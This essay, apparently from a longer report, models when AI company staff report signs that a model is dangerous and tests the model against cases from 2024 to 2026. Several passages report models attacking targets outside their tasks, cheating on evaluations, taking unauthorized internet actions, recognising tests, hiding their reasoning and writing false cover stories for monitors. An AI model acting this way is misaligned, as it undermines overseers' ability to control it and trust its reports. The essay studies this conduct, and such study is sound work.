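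Some conduct is still ambiguous. A company that published only the 11.3-hour estimate for Sol would be following METR's standard scoring method but leaving out how much the estimate depended on that method. Some employees would call this misleading and others a normal summary. Contracts can also create ambiguity. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. If OpenAI had used that right, an employee might have called it concealment and a lawyer an ordinary use of a confidentiality agreement.

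A false figure can also be an honest mistake. On September 22, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. An employee who noticed the error earlier would have had strong evidence that the published scores were wrong, but no reason to suspect dishonesty. She would probably have just told the team responsible, which still counts as a report but takes much less courage than accusing a manager of lying.

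The method from the earlier sections gives a rough idea of how much the distinction matters. Suppose that 8 of 20 engineers (40%) call a well-documented test result dangerous, while 18 of 20 (90%) say that hiding the same result would be wrong. Multiplying these shares by the earlier range for a danger to the public, 47% to 78%, gives a reporting rate of about 19% to 31% for the result and 42% to 70% for the concealment.

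The panel figures are invented, and the range comes from federal employees, who may behave differently from engineers at AI companies. The real gap could also be smaller, because a manager who hid a result has a strong reason to ignore or punish anyone who reports it. Most reports in either case would probably be internal.

### When the company has already published the result

OpenAI itself published much of the evidence about these five signs. It concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability and announced this the next day. The system card for Astra reports AISI's finding that the model attacked targets outside its task, and the decline in how much the model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI also described two unauthorized actions that Sol took on the live internet during one of AISI's tests.

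When a result is already public, an employee has no secret to report. Telling her manager may be useless too, because the manager has already read it. If the people who could act already have all her information, another report is unlikely to change anything and may not be worthwhile, even if she is certain of the danger. A forecaster who sees no reports about a published result therefore shouldn't conclude that the employees weren't worried.

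An employee may still have something to report. She might learn of a result before it is published, or know a detail that the company left out. She might also think the company's response is inadequate, but this is usually a judgment about policy on which her colleagues may disagree, so the case is ambiguous again.

We also can't learn from published results how often companies keep bad results to themselves. A report would matter most for those hidden results, but the table of five signs would be the same whether they were very rare or fairly common.

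### What a positive test is worth

Even when a good test flags a model as dangerous, the model can still be more likely not to be. Suppose 5% of models have a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research. A test detects the trait in 80% of the models that have it, but also falsely flags 10% of the models that don't. Testing 1,000 models would give the following results.

| | Has the trait | Doesn't have it | Total |
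|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Negative test | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 models that test positive have the trait, so a positive result raises the probability that a model has it from 5% to about 30%. The test catches 80% of dangerous models, but safe models are so much more common that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false positives than true positives.

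With the values used earlier, an observer whose report is sure to work should report a fairly minor problem if the probability that it is real is at least 50%, and a grave one if it is at least 7%. At 30%, she should report the grave problem but not the minor one. If her report might not work, reporting the grave problem at 30% is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least about 1 in 5.

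The same test result could therefore lead one employee to report and another to say nothing, even if both understand the statistics and take the danger equally seriously. They may disagree about whether their managers would listen.

Someone who reports every result like this one will also be wrong about 70% of the time. Reporting them all can still be reasonable when the danger is grave, but after three false alarms her colleagues may disagree and take her next report less seriously.

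A second positive result, from a test with the same accuracy and unrelated errors, would raise the probability to about 77%, above both thresholds. But tests of AI models often have similar weaknesses. If both tests gave a false alarm because the model misunderstood the same kind of instruction, the second result would add very little.

### Why the results remain disputed

The calculation assumes that everyone knows how accurate the test is and how common the trait is. For real evaluations, experts often know neither.

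Results can depend heavily on scoring and instructions. METR's three estimates for Sol come from the same test runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The lowest has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR also believes that the wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. Other models also cheat. The Decoder reports that AISI caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity evaluations, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. In another study, AISI found that giving models more computing power changes their measured ability.

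Instructions had an even larger effect on Astra. In the results that AISI gave OpenAI for the system card, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. One engineer could conclude that clear instructions nearly solve the problem. Another could reply that people often give unclear instructions, and that even the lower rate would cause many incidents in a model used millions of times.

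Different tests can rank the same two models in opposite orders. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks and planted an easier target that they weren't supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, so Astra looked much safer. AISI's simulations offered a different temptation, a simulated internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra looked much worse in those, at 29.2% against Sol's 6.3%. If one employee had seen only OpenAI's test and another had seen only AISI's, they might be equally confident but disagree about which model was safer.

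OpenAI revised the system card on September 9 to stress that seeing no failures in a test doesn't show that a model will be reliable elsewhere. The caution is sensible, but it makes it hard to say what result would show whether a model is reliable.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo Research, another group that tested Astra, found references to a possible test in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Astra misbehaved very rarely in Apollo's main test, but Apollo thought such low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days for testing.

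This can distort a result in either direction. Suppose that half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognize the test and behave well. The detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. A positive result now means a 17% chance that the model is dangerous instead of 30%, and a negative result leaves a 3.4% chance instead of 1.2%.

Suppose instead that some harmless models break the rules because they can tell the situation isn't real, as a person might rob a bank in a video game. If this raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, a model that tests positive has only a 12% chance of being dangerous. AISI raised this possibility about its own test. It found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and said the results would be notably weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that it was in a simulation.

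A model's statement that the environment was fake is not enough reason to dismiss a simulated attack. AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorized actions. It is hard for an observer to distinguish a model that behaves badly only in simulations from one that can't tell whether its environment is real.

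There is some evidence that simulations predict real behavior. In July, AI agents in one of AISI's own tests took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and Sol took the other two. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later study of the incident, tested models in simulations. Most of them sometimes took unauthorized actions, and Mythos 5 did so most often, as it had in the real incident. But this is a single incident in which one model took most of the actions, and the researchers knew about it when they designed the simulations.

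Finally, experts disagree about how likely the dangers were before any testing. Bommasani and colleagues note this disagreement about severe risks from AI, as well as the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A single test can't resolve it. If one engineer thought before the test that 1% of models had the dangerous trait and another thought that 20% did, the same positive result would raise their estimates for the tested model to 7.5% and 67%. The first estimate would be barely above the threshold for a grave danger, and the second would be above both thresholds.

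The disagreement extends to people who work on the models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some insiders believed that researchers could work out how to control the most advanced models. Others weren't convinced and thought that companies should stop training new models entirely. These insiders presumably had much better information than the public, so more information doesn't necessarily produce agreement.

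Experts can also read the same behavior in opposite ways. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra then seemed to misbehave less than Sol when OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with OpenAI's monitor flagging serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

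OpenAI takes the falling number of warnings as a sign that Astra is better behaved. Someone who shares METR's worry could point out that the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI's interpretation has some support, because Astra also left the planted target alone, which researchers could check from its actions. But AISI's simulations are evidence against it. An employee can't easily report a drop in warnings as a danger, even if she suspects that it is one.

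### Whether safety staff have a lower bar

Most research on reporting concerns ordinary employees who happened to see something wrong. AI companies employ safety researchers specifically to look for dangerous results. These researchers are used to probabilities, so a 30% chance of danger won't puzzle them, and nobody is likely to call them disloyal for mentioning it, because that is their job. Reporting rates for doubtful signs in other workplaces may therefore greatly underestimate how often safety researchers report such signs.

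This has some support, since Nicholls and colleagues found stronger intentions to report among people whose role included reporting. Reporting is also much less of a burden for someone who is expected to do it. Suppose that the burden of writing up a result is 0.5 for a safety researcher instead of 3, and that a false alarm adds 1 instead of 4. For the minor matter, her threshold falls from 0.50 to about 0.14. She should then write up the 30% result, while an engineer from another team who found it in a shared folder should still not report it.

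Being good with probabilities can also make an employee less likely to report. An untrained employee who hears that a test catches 80% of dangerous models may wrongly conclude that a positive result means an 80% chance of danger, which is above every threshold in the example. A trained colleague would correctly arrive at 30% and might wait for another test before deciding whether to report.

Specialists also see many more false alarms than other people do. According to the system card, all past alerts at the highest severity level in OpenAI's monitoring system, which is for behavior that seems to be part of a broader harmful plan, had been false alarms or staged tests. Someone who has checked every one of those alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false, but the same kind of expectation led NASA engineers to accept damaged O-rings.

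People legally required to report child abuse disagree about how much suspicion is enough, which shows that training doesn't guarantee agreement. No study described here has measured the equivalent threshold among AI safety staff. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply by giving staff invented test results with different probabilities of danger and asking which they would write up, take to a senior manager or take to a regulator.

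The answers would probably differ greatly among these three steps. A safety researcher who writes up a bad result for her team has already made a report in the sense used here, and nearly all such results may get that far. The lower bar is plausible for this step, but much less so for an employee who keeps objecting after a manager has decided to release the model, or who goes to a regulator. Neither is a routine part of her job, and either could do her serious harm. The *Challenger* engineers were specialists too, yet their warning never reached the officials who made the final decision.

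A forecaster should therefore assume that safety staff have a low threshold for writing up a worrying result, but a roughly ordinary one for challenging a decision or going outside the company. That second threshold may need to be set higher still if staff have little faith in the people in charge. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were. A researcher who believes this about her own managers may be quite sure that a model is dangerous and still see little point in telling them again.

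## Comparing the prediction with what AI employees did

An employee who has given up on her managers can stay quiet, resign, or talk to a regulator or a journalist. Between 2024 and late 2026, people at AI companies resigned, signed public letters and spoke to reporters, so we can roughly test the method against what they did.

The method predicts that employees will report a clear breach, such as a falsified result, fairly often and in detail, because they can name the rule and show what somebody did. It predicts that a disputed sign of risk will mostly stay inside the company. Any reports to outsiders would probably come late, after events have removed some of the doubt, and be vague, because employees who aren't sure what a result means can assert less.

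The method is weakest at predicting how much detail employees will disclose, because the studies behind it mostly recorded whether people reported and whom they told. It would count against the method if many employees knew about a clear breach and nobody reported it, or if a disputed sign of wrongdoing came out early and in detail. Something close to each has happened at OpenAI.

### A contract and a letter in 2024

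Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI had to promise not to criticize the company if they wanted to keep the equity they had already earned. The terms were in writing, so anyone who received the agreement could prove what it said. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He described his decision on an online forum. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy.

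His disclosure was as specific as the method predicts, but it came late. The agreements already bound more than 500 former employees, according to a forum post cited in AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource*, a collection of 22 cases from a Berlin nonprofit that supports AI insiders. If that is right, hundreds of people had proof of a clear problem and almost none of them made it public. The agreement forbade the criticism that would have exposed it, and anyone who spoke could lose a fortune. Clarity and proof apparently do little to make employees speak out when they could lose that much.

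In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to EA Crux Project's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, they said that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept them from raising legitimate safety concerns. The letter was about general risks and the obstacles to warning about them, not a worrying result from any particular model. Of the seven signatories that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) names, six had already left the companies they were writing about. OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns.

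Within a few months, the same man described a contract precisely and a danger in general terms. His character and finances hardly changed in that time, so this is better evidence for the method than a comparison of two different people. But he was free to publish the terms of a contract he had refused, while the details of an unreleased model would have been a trade secret.

### Warnings that went to executives

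In the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes the emails, which the newspaper's reporters saw. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further protections. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

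The employees could presumably show how much monitoring there was, but reasonable people can disagree about how much is enough, so the matter was only moderately clear. As predicted, they reported it internally, and the public learned of it late, on September 29, more than two months after the break-in. But the public also learned specifics, which the method doesn't predict for a debatable risk. The break-in probably explains this. In the spring the emails recorded one side of an argument about resources, but by autumn they looked like a warning that had come true, so both the employees and the newspaper had much more reason to publicize them. The break-in doesn't show, however, that better monitoring would have prevented it.

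Other warnings took years to become public. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Staff had told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. One reason was that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. The complaints became public in November 2026, after OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room and prosecutors charged one of its engineers with planting it.

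In both cases the employees had reported to people who could act, so it would have been correct to predict that they would speak up internally. They said the failure came after they reported. Some of the staff who complained about security concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

A warning in September 2026 had a very different result. OpenAI announced on September 28 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and The New York Times attributes the decision to security concerns raised by the company's own researchers. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the company had found that the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Safety staff had evidently reported bad test results to their managers, as one would expect from people whose job is to look for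 them. Outsiders learned of the decision and the general reasons for it, but few of the test results.

Executives may have been more willing to listen in September because the summer's incidents had shown what an uncontrolled model could do. Acting was also easier this time, since OpenAI had another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ready to launch the next day. An employee deciding whether to report a bad result may want to consider whether her managers have an alternative.

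### Public alarm without test results

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" open letter, which called for a slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. They wanted an international effort that would give safety research time to catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* traces the word "pacing" to Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing.

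A thousand signatures can't be treated as a thousand reports. Someone could sign without having seen anything worrying at her own company, and signing with a thousand others is much less risky than speaking up alone.

Jacob Coxon did speak up alone. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote that both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he gave up his equity by leaving before six. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to win might lead to. He told CNN that current models carried no risk of human extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

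Coxon disclosed his colleagues' belief that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, rather than a breach or a test result. He said he had heard senior people express this fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

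Coxon's warning was vague, as predicted, but it was early, since the systems Coxon fears don't exist yet. Employees may be more willing to warn about the distant future because nobody can show for years that they raised a false alarm. If an employee claims that a particular model failed a test, her company can dispute it the same day.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI that autumn is more surprising. He had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Few people can have known more about its evaluation results, but his essay in *The Atlantic* was mostly about culture. He argued that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and repairs its safeguards after something goes wrong. The incidents he cited, including the Hugging Face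 break-in, were already public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but found this nearly impossible at the company's speed. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

The broadest alarm came in Mills's Axios article of November 24, which drew on more than two dozen sources. They described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The article gives no failure rates and doesn't identify which model did what. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company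 had delayed training one recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Employees do warn outsiders about uncertain dangers, at least in general terms. Most of these warnings came after the Hugging Face break-in, and Coxon resigned days after METR's report on it, which he called a shock. Employees can cite a public incident without revealing a secret.

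Several leaks a year are also possible even if nearly everyone stays silent. In the 2010 federal survey, only 0.6% of observers told the media. If 200 employees knew of a worrying result and each had a 0.6% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70%. This assumes they decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, but it shows how a small individual rate can produce frequent news stories.

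### A disputed sign that came out in detail

The clearest exception to the prediction concerns Astra's reasoning. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies discussed new designs in which a model would reason for longer but write down less of its reasoning, which would make misbehavior harder to catch.

Safety researchers at OpenAI objected internally. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, shared a proposal against these designs, drafted by Ryan Greenblatt of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He posted it in a Slack channel of two dozen people, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written their own similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. His colleague Tomek Korbak had also been warning for months that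 the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

The method works well up to this point, because safety staff raised a disputed risk early and in detail with people who could act on it. But on September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. A specific claim about an ambiguous sign had become public within weeks of the internal debate. Pachocki called the article "confused", though he also worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

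Nobody has publicly established who told The Information, or why. The source may have wanted to warn people, or may just have thought a new technique was interesting news. If the source was only sharing news, the article is poor evidence about how employees respond to signs of danger.

OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and the company fired all three a week later. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and it denies punishing them for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers have described. The three call OpenAI's reasons pretexts and say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Balesni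 says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

The two sides also disagree about details. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal but also had other reasons. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, says the company faulted how he communicated with METR but gave him no specifics. Wang says she was told the reason was her access to an executive's email, while OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. Outsiders haven't seen the investigation's findings and can't tell which account is right.

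OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, after he had warned that the company's security was inadequate. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

What the remaining employees believe matters more for a forecast than which side is right. Korbak says that former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is plausible. Suppose that this fear doubles the cost of a report, C, from 3 to 6 in the reporting rule, with F still at 4 and a report that is sure to work. The reporting threshold then rises from 50% to about 71% for a minor matter (B = 10), but only from about 7% to 10% for a grave one (B = 100). Dismissals like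 these might therefore silence people with minor or moderate worries while barely affecting those who expect a catastrophe.

The researchers' posts from before the dismissals suggest that most public warnings are also vague because companies tolerate opinions more readily than disclosures of technical details. On September 10, Balesni wrote on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI seems to have tolerated opinions like these, but it treated the article about Astra's design as a leak. Similarly, Anthropic has agreed to let its staff share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model designs. AIWI also describes a press report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT to compare leaked articles with internal messages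 and find out who had access to the information.

An employee may be vague because she is unsure, because the details are secret, or because they would identify her. The method predicts vagueness only for the first reason, so it may be right about many of these cases by accident. Robinson, for example, didn't sound unsure. A clear breach that could be described only by revealing technical secrets would help separate these explanations, but none of the cases here clearly fits that description.

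### How well the prediction did

The clarity ratings in this table are judgments about how each matter would have looked to a typical employee at the time.

| Case | Clarity | Who heard first | What outsiders learned | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | High | The public | The terms, after hundreds had signed | Partly: specific but late |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Low | The public | General risks and obstacles to warning | Yes |
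| OpenAI's security, from before late 2022 | Medium | Leaders and the board | Details, about four years later | Partly: late but specific |
| Emails about monitoring, before July 2026 | Medium | Executives | Details, months later | Partly: late but specific |
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | Low | The public | A demand for a slowdown | Yes |
| Astra's less visible reasoning, summer 2026 | Low | Chief scientist, a board member | A specific technique, within weeks | No |
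| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Low | The public | Colleagues' fears about future AI | Mostly: vague but early |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results, September 2026 | Medium | OpenAI's management | The decision and general reasons | Yes |
| Robinson's resignation, autumn 2026 | Medium | The public | Criticism of culture, known incidents | Yes |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Low to medium | Colleagues, then a reporter | General alarm from unnamed sources | Yes |

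Five of the ten cases fit the prediction, four fit in part and one doesn't. This is a modest success, and weaker than it looks, because vague warnings are easy to find and nearly all of them count as a fit.

These cases hardly test the prediction about clear breaches, since only the exit agreements qualify. The 16 anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected, from March 2025 to February 2026, add a little evidence. In one, journalists obtained a 200-page internal document in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said that its chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material. Both disclosures gave specifics about conduct that almost anyone would call wrong.

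But employees were also specific when the wrongdoing was more debatable. In April 2025, insiders disclosed that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. How much testing is enough is a matter of opinion, as is how much monitoring is enough. Employees seem able to give details about what a company did even when people disagree about whether it was wrong, but they are much vaguer about what a model might do. Whether employees are describing a company's conduct or a model's risks may therefore predict how specific they are better than the clarity of the wrongdoing does.

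AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed, relying on public sources without asking the companies to confirm them. Vague complaints are less likely to make the news, and therefore less likely to enter such a collection, so the collection makes anonymous disclosures look more specific than they usually are.

### What AI staff say about reporting

AIWI has also surveyed staff at leading AI companies. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who donates to the group, summarized the answers in the Cognitive Revolution episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. About half of the respondents weren't confident that they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. All respondents doubted that regulators would understand their concerns, let alone act on them, and more than 90% couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers.

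The first answer supports the method, because it suggests that ambiguity is a common obstacle even for people who understand the technology. The second may explain why so many of these cases reached journalists, whereas federal employees hardly ever went to the press. An employee who thinks a regulator wouldn't understand her, and who knows the company has broken no law, has few outsiders to turn to besides journalists.

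People who answer a survey from a whistleblower group are probably more worried than their colleagues, and unanimous answers often come from small samples. The figures are therefore more useful for identifying obstacles than for measuring how common they are.

Employees also doubt their companies' internal channels. In interviews for *Call on AI Companies*, a post for a campaign to make companies publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them and thought dismissal less likely. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI still considers OpenAI's revised 13-page policy the most comprehensive that a leading AI company has published. When it made that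 assessment, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

Employees who do speak up still tend to raise their concerns internally first. In most of the named cases that AIWI studied, including some at Facebook, Google and Tesla, the employee did this. So did three-quarters of the people who have received awards from the SEC's whistleblower program. Both groups consist of people who eventually went outside their organizations, so they can't show how many employees reported internally and then gave up.

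A newer anonymous survey could help test the prediction. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and plans to publish the results. It asks about barriers to speaking up, how employees evaluate concerns, and which channels they use. All questions are optional, and the organizers check that respondents work at these companies by asking trivia that only insiders would know.

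### The signs that nobody reported

Every case in the table became public because somebody spoke or a company made an announcement. As with *Challenger* and Theranos, the table omits warning signs that came to nothing. It leaves out employees who stayed silent, which makes AI staff look more willing to report than they are, and employees whose managers gave them a good answer, which makes their companies look less responsive than they are.

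Most of the press accounts also rest on unnamed sources, who may be right but whom readers can't question. Several of them described their own warnings, which they may remember as clearer and firmer than they were. The emails about monitoring are stronger evidence because reporters saw them. Some of Mills's sources worked outside the two companies, so her count of more than two dozen sources isn't a count of employees who reported something.

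The timing of the coverage adds another bias. After the Hugging Face break-in, reporters looked for people who had warned about security and found some. If the agents had stayed inside their test, the two emails would probably have been forgotten, along with warnings about problems that never arose. OpenAI also accounts for most of the cases here and for six of AIWI's 16. It may have more problems than its rivals, its staff may talk more, or more reporters may be watching it.

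The largest gap in the evidence is the number of signs that employees saw. If they saw 20 as serious as the ten in the table, half have become public, but if they saw 1,000, 1% have. The Board could calculate a reporting rate for federal employees because it asked thousands of them what they had seen and then whom they had told. Nobody has published a comparable count for AI companies.
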